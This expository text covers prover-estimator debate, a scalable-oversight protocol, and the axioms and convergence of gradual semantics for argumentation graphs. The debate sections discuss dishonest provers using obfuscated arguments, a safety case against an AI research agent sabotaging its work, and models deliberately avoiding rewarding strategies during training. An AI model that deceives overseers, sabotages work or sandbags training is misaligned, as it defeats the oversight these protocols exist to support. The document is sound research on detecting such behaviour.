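Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. The first, completeness, is that a prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, if two conditions hold: the prover knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and its way of splitting the question is stable for the chosen ρ. In the example with the reports, this minimum is 0.25. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of the questions, the guarantee holds for all but a fraction of at most 2γ.

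Soundness applies to every prover, including one that uses obfuscated or unstable arguments. For each prover strategy, there is an estimator strategy that keeps the prover's average reward at or below

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving the estimator more computation. With the numbers from the example, a prover that is right about 60% of questions would average at most 0.15 plus the margin, while an honest prover with stable arguments could average 0.25. The best strategy for the prover is therefore to answer correctly almost all the time, provided that it has to commit to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can.

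The estimator needs more computation than the prover, in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The term 2^(3q) grows from 512 with three subclaims to over a billion with ten, because the estimator has to track every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small fixed number.

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to find its strategy in practice. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to all combinations. As long as some strategy built from the prover's own abilities can profit by betting against these probabilities, the proof adjusts them in the direction that removes the profit. This must stop after a limited number of adjustments, so the resulting estimator has limited size. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate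 is needed, so training has to find a good estimator by other means.

### Stability

Stability limits how much the truth of a claim can change when its subclaims' probabilities change slightly. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if the claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every joint distribution of the subclaims' answers.

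Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. If there are 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and overturning 100 of those leaves 300, which is not a majority. If an error always overturns exactly 100 of the 400, chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, and the claim always fails. Here ε is 1/4 and the probability of a wrong answer is 1, or 4ε, so ρ is 4. No other pattern of errors makes a wrong answer more likely for the same ε.

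The definition allows for errors that occur together. If each favourable study is wrong with probability 0.05, there could be a 20% chance that 100 of them fail at once, perhaps because they share a faulty method. The claim would then be wrong with probability 0.2, which is 4 × 0.05. If the errors were independent, the majority would be extremely unlikely to fail.

An argument that depends on every subclaim is much less stable. Suppose a claim holds only if all q subclaims hold, and all of them do. Now suppose that, with probability qε, an error makes exactly one randomly chosen subclaim false. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability only ε, but the claim is wrong with probability qε, so ρ is q. With 20 subclaims and a 1% chance of error in each, the claim can be wrong with probability 0.2. If one subclaim is actually false, however, ρ is only 1, because the claim becomes true only if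 the answer for that subclaim changes. A prover that can point to the false step in a proof therefore has a very stable argument that the proof fails.

In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, it is on the order of 64 if ρ is 4. By comparison, in an ordinary recursive debate with three rounds and ten subclaims per round, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw in about one debate in 1,000. For a ten-step conjunction, ρ is 10, so prover-estimator debate also needs on the order of 1,000 debates.

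A prover defending a large program could make its argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the argument still holds if a few turn out to be unconvincing. A mathematical proof doesn't allow this, since every step is necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have a computer check the mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the empirical ones. They do not know whether relevant questions divide cleanly into these two kinds of subclaim.

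According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The earlier definition bounded changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to the others, whereas the corrected one bounds changes in its marginal probability, which is its probability when those answers are not given. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not authors of the original work, found and fixed the error.

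The example of the ten ranges shows how much marginal and conditional probabilities can differ. Each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.9, where the correct value would be 1 if there were no factor. But given that the first nine subclaims are true, the tenth has a probability of 0. A rule that applies only to small changes in conditional probabilities therefore doesn't cover this distribution, even though each marginal probability has changed by only 0.1.

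The rules also changed. In the forum post, the estimator could state each probability assuming the earlier subclaims were true, and the judge decided in each round whether the probabilities were consistent. The estimator now states the whole joint distribution, and a random draw replaces the judge's decision in every round but the last. The post also reports a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. That proof predates the correction, so it concerns the earlier definition.

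Instability affects only completeness. If a true claim has no stable argument, the prover may earn no more by defending it than by defending a false one, but instability does not give the prover an incentive to defend false claims. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. They expect the protocol to give no answer where stability fails, which would make it less useful without making it less safe. They also need evidence that the models tried hard during training, because a model that deliberately avoided some rewarding strategies might never reach the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

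### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. In place of the judge, larger commercial models voted on the final subclaims.

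Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its stated probabilities and the truth. They updated the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning. This schedule follows the theory, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it.

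Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 0.5.

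Guan and Hou call the problem an "incentive–optimization mismatch". Honest play may be the best strategy in the game, but training improves a model in small steps, and the rewards were too noisy to show which steps were better. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers less reliable. This made the estimator harder to train, which weakened the prover's training signal.

The diagnosis fits the results, but the experiment is weak evidence for Guan and Hou's stronger claim that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. The prover had at most 20 updates in 100 rounds and barely changed, so the experiment did not test whether the prover gains from dishonesty. They list the small models and shallow debates as limitations, and they included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. They also describe a conventional debate as a baseline but report no results for it, and they give no accuracy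 on questions held back from training.

The experiment departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on larger models' true-or-false labels for the subclaims. In a real use of debate, the judge could check only the last subclaim. Even with this extra help, the estimator did not learn to give good probabilities for loosely worded subclaims about a long text. Guan and Hou propose training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and only then letting the prover play against it.

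### Has the protocol solved the problem?

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had asked how to tell honest arguments that are long and fragile from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol can always avoid accepting the dishonest ones by rejecting both kinds. Prover-estimator debate does this efficiently, but an honest debater with only a fragile argument still cannot win. She therefore found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

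Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, his co-author on the safety case, objected that the new result might not surprise someone who already knew that obfuscation threatened only completeness, but most people who had heard of the problem did not know this. Her assessment and Pfau's objection can both be right. The theorem removes the worry that a dishonest debater will win by obfuscation, at least when the players have the same knowledge, but it leaves open how many true answers have arguments that the protocol would accept.

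Barnes also objected that the stability condition, under its earlier definition, excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such an argument with ρ = q, but her objection still holds in practice because the argument earns so small a reward that the protocol has no advantage over ordinary recursive debate.

The remaining question is partly empirical. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have found more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where debaters would easily spot any flaw, as mathematicians would in the proof about the quick test. A judge could then trust some long arguments that are not stable. Irving said experiments since the original work had been too small in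 various ways to detect the problem, and he and Barnes both wanted more studies with human participants.

Another reader asked what happens if the judge is biased, for example by rating cheerful statements as more probable than gloomy ones. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit the bias. The estimator would then have to either disagree with the judge or be inconsistent, and would lose either way. Irving acknowledged that systematic human error could undermine the method before the rules of the debate have any effect. Rewarding players for accurate probabilities makes them predict the judge's answers accurately, but those answers match the truth only if the judge is reliable.

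### Compared with a QBAF

A QBAF and a prover-estimator debate can both start from a claim and several doubtful considerations, but they get and use their numbers differently.

| | QBAF with a gradual semantics | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the numbers | voters, experts or a language model, before the calculation | the estimator, during the debate |
| What corrects them | nothing in the formula | the prover's bets and the judge's last answer |
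| What combines them | the aggregation and influence functions | a true-or-false rule applied to a joint distribution |
| What comes out | a final strength for every argument | a reward for each player, and the prover's answer |

How the numbers combine makes a large difference. Suppose each of the three inspection reports independently has a 0.7 probability of mentioning cracks in the steel. The claim's probability is 0.784 if it needs at least two such reports, and 0.343 if it needs all three. In a QBAF, the reports would be three supporters with a base score of 0.7 each. If the claim has a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.99 in both cases, because a support arrow doesn't encode how many supporters the claim needs.

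The combining step is closer to the constellations approach, but it applies the rule to each possible combination of true and false subclaims instead of to each possible graph. The estimator's number for a claim is therefore meant as a probability, and the players can check it against the numbers for the subclaims.

The test works only if someone can already check the subclaims. The council's claim that the bridge will need replacing within ten years does not qualify, because no prover knows whether it is true and no judge can look it up. The drug example qualifies because its claim is that most published studies favour the drug, which someone can check by reading them, and not that the drug works. Prover-estimator debate deals with an estimator's uncertainty about questions that the prover can answer, but it has no special method for questions that nobody can answer yet.

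The council could still use it for part of the problem. It could ask the players how many similar bridges with cracked girders were replaced within ten years, and how many without cracks were. The records contain the answers, and even if there are too many for the council to read, the judge could check the single entry that decides the last round. Bayes's rule needs these frequencies, and a QBAF leaves them out. The council would then have to decide how far the records apply to its own bridge, which neither player can look up.

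A QBAF is still better at showing people the reasons on both sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments found in the original form of debate. In the bridge graph, the council can read and question the objection that the paint reading came from photographs. An estimator that took the same objection into account would only state a lower probability for the paint theory, and the council would not learn about the photographs.

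## Rules that a strength score should obey

Nobody knows the correct strength of the bridge claim, so the gradual semantics can't be tested by comparing their scores with it. Researchers test them indirectly, using the axiomatic method. They state rules that any sensible score should follow, such as "a new objection never makes a claim stronger". For each semantics, they either prove that a rule always holds or find a graph where it fails.

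Amgoud and Ben-Naim list thirteen rules for graphs with attacks, supports and base scores. Other researchers have proposed many more, often for graphs with only attacks or only supports. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) collects 29 rules from the literature and sorts them into eleven groups, each expressing one idea. For example, "an argument without attackers keeps its base score" and "an argument without supporters keeps its base score" are the same idea applied to different graphs. The paper shows that two broad principles, balance and monotonicity, imply all 29 rules.

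### Eight rules

In what follows, w(x) is the base score of an argument x and σ(x) is its final strength.

Independence means that unrelated disputes do not affect each other. If no arrows connect the bridge graph to a graph about the library roof, each bridge argument x has the same score σ(x) whether we score the graphs separately or together. The classical method of stable extensions breaks this rule. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together attack every argument outside the set. If the roof graph is a single argument that attacks itself, the combined graph has no stable extension, so the method no longer gives verdicts on the bridge arguments.

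Directionality is the rule that a new arrow pointing at y leaves σ(x) unchanged if no path of arrows leads from y to x. In the bridge example, the objection about photographs (b) attacks the paint theory (a), so a second attack on a can weaken a without changing b's strength.

Neutrality means that an argument with a strength of 0 has no effect on other arguments, so if σ(y) = 0, then σ(x) is the same with or without y in the graph. Baroni and colleagues describe a semantics that deliberately breaks this rule by counting attackers. It divides the base score by 1 + n + m, where n is the number of attackers and m is their average strength. An argument with a base score of 1 and one attacker of strength 0 therefore falls to 0.5. Munro and colleagues point out that neutrality also has a drawback, because one cannot then tell from a score of 0 whether an argument is unacceptable or merely useless.

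Balance compares the attackers and supporters of an argument x. Baroni and colleagues call one group of arguments at least as strong as another if each member of the second can be matched with a different member of the first that is at least as strong. If the attackers and supporters are equally strong, σ(x) = w(x). If the attackers are stronger, σ(x) < w(x), unless w(x) is already 0. If the supporters are stronger, σ(x) > w(x), unless w(x) is already 1. For example, if x has a base score of 0.5 and one attacker and one supporter, each of strength 0.8, σ(x) must be 0.5. If the attacker's strength rises to 0.9, σ(x) must fall below 0.5. Balance does not constrain σ(x) when the attackers have strengths 0.9 and 0.1 and the supporters have strengths 0.8 and 0.2, because neither pair is at least as strong as the other.

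Monotonicity requires that σ(x) ≤ σ(y) whenever y has at least as high a base score as x, supporters at least as strong, and attackers no stronger. Strict monotonicity also requires any real advantage to change the score, so adding an attacker of strength above 0 must lower any score above 0, and adding a supporter of strength above 0 must raise any score below 1. Suppose two claims have equal base scores and each has an attacker of strength 0.9, but one also has an attacker of strength 0.4. A semantics that counts only the strongest attacker gives both claims the same score, which monotonicity allows but strict monotonicity forbids.

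The last two rules correspond to Potyka's objections to the Euler-based semantics. Duality requires σ(x′) = 1 − σ(x) for a claim x and its opposite x′. The opposite has base score 1 − w(x), the supporters of x attack it, and the attackers of x support it. For example, if one attacker lowers a claim from 0.9 to 0.7, the same argument should raise the opposite claim from 0.1 to 0.3.

Open-mindedness means that enough new arguments can push any score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. For any base score, existing arguments and ε > 0, adding enough attackers of strength 1 should bring σ(x) below ε, and adding enough such supporters should bring it above 1 − ε. For example, a claim with a base score of 0.9 and one weak supporter should still fall close to 0 if enough attackers of strength 1 are added.

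### Which semantics obey which rules

In the table, "mostly" means the rule holds whenever every base score in the graph is strictly between 0 and 1, but can fail otherwise. None of the graphs have loops.

| Rule | DF-QuAD | Euler-based | Quadratic energy | Double-ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Directionality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutrality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
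| Balance | mostly | mostly | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | mostly | mostly | mostly | no |
| Duality | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Open-mindedness | no | no | yes | yes |

Amgoud and Ben-Naim's results cover the first six rules for DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics, and the other entries follow from the formulas. Three of the entries correct their results. DF-QuAD obeys strict monotonicity when base scores are strictly between 0 and 1, because no strength then reaches 1 and each new attacker or supporter changes the product in its formula. Amgoud and Ben-Naim list it as breaking this rule even when all base scores are below 1. The Euler-based semantics breaks both balance and strict monotonicity at a base score of 0, where its formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0 whatever the support. Balance requires a supported argument to rise, and strict monotonicity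 requires each further supporter to raise it. Amgoud and Ben-Naim say that this semantics obeys all their rules when base scores are below 1.

Double-ReLU breaks strict monotonicity because it cuts off results above 1. When two inspection findings of strength 0.8 support the bridge claim, the claim stays at 1 after any objection weaker than about 0.24. A weak but valid objection would therefore not lower the score of a debater with a large lead.

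### Saturation in DF-QuAD

Suppose the council considers the inspection finding beyond doubt and gives it a base score of 1. DF-QuAD's combined support for the bridge claim is then at its limit of 1. With the paint theory at 0.3, the claim therefore scores 0.85 whether one inspection found cracks or fifty did.

Likewise, if the opponent has one attacker of strength 1, the combined attack is 1 and any other attackers have no effect. The net support is then 0 and the claim returns to its base score of 0.5, so one objection cancels out fifty findings. Alfano and colleagues designed double-ReLU partly to avoid this.

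Saturation matters in practice even below 1. Under DF-QuAD, three findings of strength 0.9 combine to 0.999, so a fourth adds less than 0.001. This still obeys strict monotonicity, but the increase is too small to matter to a judge.

Saturation is defensible where a strength of 1 means proof, as it can for a step in mathematics, because more evidence adds nothing to a proof. But the council's base score measures whether the inspection really found cracks. Everyone can agree that it did and still doubt that the cracks will force a replacement, so further findings should still count.

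### Attack and support in the Euler-based semantics

In the Euler-based semantics, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out, but alone they have unequal effects. From a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 1 raises an argument to 0.68, while one attacker of strength 1 lowers it only to 0.37. Adding more such supporters moves the score toward 1, but adding more such attackers moves it only toward 0.25.

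The wording of the question therefore affects the answer. Suppose twenty arguments of strength 1 all indicate that the bridge will last, and the claims "the bridge will need replacing" and "the bridge will not need replacing" each have a base score of 0.5. The first claim gets a strength of 0.25 and the second gets almost 1, which add up to about 1.25. In a zero-sum debate, the debater assigned to defend the claim as worded would have an advantage.

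Amgoud and Ben-Naim argue for the reverse of this asymmetry, holding that an attack should count at least as much as a support. Their Franklin rule says that adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength must never raise an argument's strength. The Euler-based semantics obeys this rule because the two cancel in the aggregation step, before the asymmetric influence function is applied.

Under another of their rules, inertia, one new supporter can close at most half of the remaining distance to 1. Whether the formula obeys this rule depends on one of its constants. *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, a shorter account of the same work by Amgoud and Ben-Naim, leaves inertia out and uses the constant e, which breaks the rule. For example, from a base score of 0.5, two supporters of strength 0.99 give a strength of 0.84, and a third raises it to 0.93, closing more than half of the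 remaining gap. The longer article includes inertia and uses 2 instead, so one supporter never closes more than half.

### Many weak objections or one strong one

None of the eight rules determines whether many weak attackers may outweigh one strong attacker. Baroni and colleagues describe three attack-only semantics from 2017 that differ on this point. The first divides the base score by 1 plus the strength of the strongest attacker, the second counts attackers, and the third divides the base score by 1 plus the sum of the attackers' strengths. The table compares these and three of the semantics for bipolar graphs on an argument with a base score of 1.

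| | One attacker of strength 1 | Six attackers of strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker only | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Number of attackers | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Sum of strengths | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| DF-QuAD | 0 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Double-ReLU | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Munro and colleagues use the same numbers to contrast sums with DF-QuAD's product. Six attackers of strength 0.2 do more damage than one of strength 1 under a sum, but no number of them can match the stronger attacker under DF-QuAD. DF-QuAD does not always favour quality over quantity, however, since eleven attackers of strength 0.2 do more damage than one of strength 0.9.

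One reason to favor quality over quantity is that a real refutation should not be worth the same as a handful of quibbles, and counting quibbles rewards a debater for producing them. But weak evidence can accumulate, which is a reason to favor quantity. Suppose each of six independent observations is 1.5 times as likely if the bridge is sound as if it is failing. Together they multiply the odds that it is sound by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which is more than a single observation with a ratio of 10 would. But if the six observations are one report quoted six times, they multiply the odds by only 1.5.

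The right way to combine the strengths of several arguments depends on whether the arguments are independent, which the graph does not record. When the sources depend on one another, Munro and colleagues recommend a combining function that returns x for any number of copies of x. The maximum is one such function. It counts two attackers of strength 0.4 as 0.4, while a sum capped at 1 would count them as 0.8.

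### Rules that conflict

Amgoud and Ben-Naim prove that their thirteen rules are compatible. Other equally reasonable rules conflict with some of these thirteen, or with each other.

Discounting repetition conflicts with strict monotonicity, which requires every attacker with strength above 0 to lower its target's score. A second attacker of strength 0.4 breaks this rule if it adds nothing to the effect of the first. A semantics that uses only the strengths cannot discount copies and also fully count independent arguments that happen to be equally strong.

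Conclusive refutation conflicts with strict monotonicity if the rule has no exceptions. If learning that Tweety is a penguin lowers the strength of "Tweety flies" to 0, a second objection cannot lower it further. Baroni and colleagues therefore allow versions of the rule with exceptions at the ends of the scale. Amgoud and Ben-Naim's resilience rule avoids the problem by keeping σ(x) strictly between 0 and 1 whenever w(x) is. They call this rule optional because it would prevent a conclusive objection from fully defeating a deductive argument.

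Duality conflicts with giving attacks priority over supports. Take a claim with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker and one supporter of equal strength. The opposite claim has the same base score and the same pair of strengths, so a rule that uses only these numbers must give both claims the same score. Duality requires the two scores to add up to 1, so each is 0.5 and neither argument has priority. A court that presumes innocence has to give up duality, because it gives priority to attacks on the claim of guilt. A debate that treats both sides equally can't give attacks this priority.

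*Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2026) proposes sixteen principles for graphs in which attacks have weights and can themselves be attacked. In the paper's example, someone wants to replace a broken washing machine, and someone else replies that it works perfectly after a repair with instructions from a website. The objection that the website is unreliable targets the reply's attack on the first argument, not the reply itself. In the bridge example, this kind of attack could let someone question how much the photographs matter without questioning that they exist. Anyone defining a semantics for these graphs has to decide whether to score attacks in the same way as arguments, and the paper develops one family of semantics for each answer.

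### Five hundred semantics on one graph

Munro and colleagues' test of 515 semantics shows how much freedom remains without such rules. They took eight standard ways of combining numbers, including the average, the product and the maximum, and tried every combination of one for the attackers, one for the supporters and one for the final step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 semantics, to which they added DF-QuAD, the Euler-based semantics and quadratic energy. They ran them all on one graph of 23 arguments, whose central argument has a base score of 0.5 and almost evenly matched attackers and supporters.

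The three established semantics gave it 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50. The others covered the whole scale, with at least one result in every interval of width 0.04. One combination, which averages the attackers, averages the supporters and then multiplies, gave 0.12. Replacing only the multiplication with the formula DF-QuAD uses to combine supporters raised the score to 0.88.

Requiring balance would rule out most of these results. Munro and colleagues list scores for twelve of the new semantics, ranging from 0 to 0.99, and report that all but one visibly break the rules about stronger attackers and stronger supporters. The exception gives 0.52, close to the scores from the three established semantics. However, it counts only the strongest attacker but lets supporters accumulate, so it breaks the rules on other graphs. With attackers of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 and supporters of 0.5 and 0.5, it raises a base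 score of 0.5 to 0.55, although the attackers are stronger.

Balance constrains the score more in this graph than it usually does, because the two sides are nearly equal. When one side is clearly stronger, balance determines only whether the score rises or falls. For the original bridge claim, it requires a score above 0.5, which both DF-QuAD (0.75) and quadratic energy (0.546) satisfy.

### Which rules a probability needs

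A score meant to be a probability must satisfy duality, because the probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1. Several of the other rules are only convenient, and correct probabilities can break them.

Under directionality, an argument can affect another's strength only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Suppose three load tests show that a bridge is sound. The council should now be less sure that the inspectors really found cracks in the steel, because a sound bridge makes such a finding less likely. But the load tests attack the claim that the bridge is unsafe, and no arrow leads to the inspection finding, so the finding's strength stays at 0.8. Directionality makes it possible to compute all the strengths in one pass, but it also stops evidence about a claim from changing the credibility of the arguments for it.

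Monotonicity can fail as well. Suppose one inspector reports cracks only in the north girder, and another reports cracks only in the south girder. Either report alone supports the claim, but together they cast doubt on both inspectors, so the council could reasonably end up less convinced than after one report. Even neutrality has exceptions. If a capable opponent searches hard for objections and finds only a worthless one, this suggests there are no good ones.

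The open-mindedness rule should exempt arguments with a base score of 1. Alfano and colleagues criticise a semantics modelled on neural networks because it leaves such arguments at 1 under any attack. Probabilities behave the same way, since Bayes's rule never moves a credence of exactly 0 or 1. The proper remedy is to avoid assigning a base score of 1 to a claim that is open to doubt.

This neural semantics is closer to Bayes's rule than the others. According to the formula Alfano and colleagues give, it multiplies the odds of the base score by e^N, where N is the net support. With a base score of 0.05 and a net support of 1.1, it gives 0.14, as Bayes's rule does with a likelihood ratio of 3. But this agreement requires the supporters' strengths to be logarithms of likelihood ratios, which a QBAF does not ensure. Because no strength exceeds 1, a single supporter can multiply the odds by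 at most 2.72, however decisive it is.

The neural semantics and quadratic energy both obey all eight rules when base scores are strictly between 0 and 1. With the same base score of 0.05 and net support of 1.1, quadratic energy gives 0.57. If the council sets money aside whenever the chance of replacement is above 30%, it would do so under quadratic energy but not under the neural semantics.

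## Whether scores settle when arguments form loops

Computing strengths in one pass works only if no path of arrows leads from an argument back to itself. It fails in the bridge example once the inspectors reply (r) that their photographs are as good as tests. This reply and the objection about photographs (b) attack each other, so each one's strength depends on the other's.

A gradual semantics can still score this graph if it finds a fixed point, a set of strengths that the update rule leaves unchanged. If b and r have base scores of 0.5, their DF-QuAD strengths x and y must satisfy x = 0.5(1 − y) and y = 0.5(1 − x). The only solution is 1/3 for each, and repeated updates approach it (0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on). The paint theory then has a strength of 0.40 and the bridge claim 0.70, whereas the grounded labelling left all four arguments undecided. If r has a base score of 0.9 instead,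 b falls to 0.09 and the bridge claim to 0.63, so the quality of the reply now affects the bridge claim's strength.

Other loops may have no fixed point, several, or one that repeated updates never reach. The first case is rare. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if strengths stay between 0 and 1 and the update rule has no jumps. If strengths are unbounded, there may be no fixed point. For example, one semantics that Mossakowski and Neuhaus discuss adds the net support, divided by a constant, to the base score. If the constant is 1 and two arguments with base scores of 0.5 support each other, each would have to be 0.5 stronger than the other, which is impossible.

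### Mutual attack and mutual support

If two arguments with base scores of 1 attack each other, DF-QuAD gives them strengths x = 1 − y and y = 1 − x. Both start at 1, so both fall to 0 at the first update. Neither then has an effective attacker, so both return to 1, and the strengths alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever. However, every pair of strengths that adds up to 1 is a fixed point, including (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0).

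When both base scores are 0.9, the only fixed point gives each argument a strength of about 0.474. The updates converge to it slowly, passing through 0.09, 0.819, 0.163 and 0.753 and taking 36 rounds to come within 0.01. Raising one base score from 0.9 to 0.99 turns this draw into a clear win, with final strengths of 0.908 and 0.083, yet few judges could reliably estimate a difference that small.

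Circular support raises a different problem: the scores converge, but doubtful statements can make each other certain. Suppose a contractor and an auditor vouch for each other, and each statement has a base score of 0.1. DF-QuAD raises both scores to 0.19, then to 0.271, and eventually to 1. The same happens from any base score above 0.

| Two arguments that | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based | Double-ReLU |
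|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack each other, base scores 1 | never settles | 0.682 | 1 | 0.667 |
| attack each other, base scores 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.639 | 0.862 | 0.600 |
| support each other, base scores 0.1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.200 |
| support each other, base scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.648 | 0.609 | 1 |

The Euler-based semantics settles in the first row only because it never changes the strength of an argument with a base score of 1, so two contradictory arguments both keep full strength.

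### Graphs with several answers

In 2011, Leite and Martins proposed a method that scores online debates using base scores taken from votes. Its standard version gives the same results as DF-QuAD on graphs that contain only attacks. Leite and Martins conjectured that such graphs always have exactly one fixed point when base scores are below 1. *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation* (Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017) proves this for graphs with up to three arguments and refutes it for graphs with four.

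The counterexample resembles a small debate, with arguments a and c on one side and b and d on the other. Each argument attacks both arguments on the opposite side, and all four have a base score of 1/1.1, or about 0.909. There are three fixed points. In the first, every argument scores 0.366. In the second, a and c score 0.889 while b and d score 0.011, and the third reverses these scores. The Nixon graph also has one preferred extension for each side, but in this example the fixed point at 0.366 adds a compromise between them.

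Repeated updates reach none of the three fixed points. All four arguments start with equal strengths and stay equal, and their strengths eventually alternate between about 0.889 and 0.011. Solving the equations for other base scores shows that a graph of this shape has three fixed points whenever the common base score is above 0.75. Under quadratic energy, strengths settle with two arguments on each side, but with three on each side and base scores of 0.9, they alternate between about 0.75 and 0.15.

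Amgoud and colleagues consider dividing every base score by the number of arguments in the graph, which guarantees a single fixed point, and then scaling the results back up. But then unrelated arguments affect the ranking. In their example, one argument scores 0.7074 and another scores 0.7058. Adding 1,000 arguments with no connection to either changes the scores to 0.9074 and 0.97, which reverses their order.

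### When convergence is certain

The mutual attack with base scores of 0.9 converges because each update shrinks differences. If two starting points differ by at most d in every strength, they differ by at most 0.9d after one round. An update rule is a contraction if it always multiplies the largest difference by at most some fixed factor below 1. A contraction converges from any starting point, and it has only one fixed point, because an update would have to bring two fixed points closer together while leaving both unchanged. With base scores of 1, the factor is 1, so neither convergence nor a single fixed point is guaranteed.

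Mossakowski and Neuhaus apply this reasoning to semantics that add up strengths. If an argument has n incoming arrows and no strength changes by more than d, its net support changes by at most nd. If the influence function has a slope of at most m, the argument's strength changes by at most mnd. The updates therefore converge if mn is below 1 for the argument with the most incoming arrows. The slope is less than 1/4 for the Euler-based semantics and at most 0.65 for quadratic energy. Potyka extends the method to DF-QuAD, whose slope is at most the larger of w and 1 − w.

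| Semantics | Incoming arrows per argument for which convergence is certain | Incoming arrows in a known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Euler-based | up to 4 | 6 |
| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 |
| DF-QuAD | 1, if base scores are strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 with base scores of 1, otherwise 2 |

The Euler-based semantics still converges with five incoming arrows per argument if every base score is above about 0.45. Only arrows from inside a loop count, because the strengths of outside arguments that feed into it can be calculated first.

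Mossakowski and Neuhaus also show how to build graphs on which strengths can fail to settle. The graphs have two groups of k arguments, one with a higher base score than the other. Every argument attacks all members of its own group, including itself, and supports all members of the other group. The stronger group therefore lowers its own strength and raises the weaker group's. If a single round makes the groups equally strong or reverses their order, the next round drives them apart again, and they never settle. They prove that this happens for some group size and base scores under every well-behaved semantics that adds up strengths, so no such semantics converges on all graphs.

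A semantics can avoid non-convergence by counting only each argument's strongest attacker and strongest supporter. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that the Euler-based influence function then converges on every graph.

### Potyka's trade-off

Potyka shows that the drawback of this guarantee is a limit on how far a strength can move from its base score. The limit is the largest possible net support multiplied by the slope. If only the strongest attacker and supporter count, the net support stays between −1 and 1, and the Euler-based slope is at most 1/4, so no argument can move by more than 0.25. In Potyka's example, an argument with a base score of 0.9 has a strength of 0.862 whether it has one attacker of strength 0.9 or a hundred. Under quadratic energy, which has no such guarantee, a hundred of these attackers reduce its strength to 0.001.

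Another way to make an existing semantics more conservative is to divide the net support by a constant. If DF-QuAD divides it by 2, the two arguments with base scores of 1 settle at 2/3 each. But then no argument can lose more than half its base score, even to a conclusive refutation, so the semantics is no longer open-minded in the sense used earlier. Larger constants guarantee convergence on more graphs, but in the limit every argument keeps its base score.

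### Smaller steps

Potyka's remedy changes the size of the updates and leaves the formula alone. Instead of replacing each strength with the value the formula gives, it moves the strength a small fraction of the way there. With a fraction of 0.1, the mutual attack with base scores of 1 goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and settles at 0.5 for each argument. The ordinary method takes steps of size 1, which overshoot. The continuous version is what remains as the steps shrink towards zero, and a set of differential equations describes it:

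rate of change of a strength = (value from the formula) − (current strength).

If the continuous version settles, it settles at a fixed point of the original formula. On graphs without loops, it gives the same strengths as the original formula. It avoids the trade-off because it doesn't limit how far an argument's strength can move.

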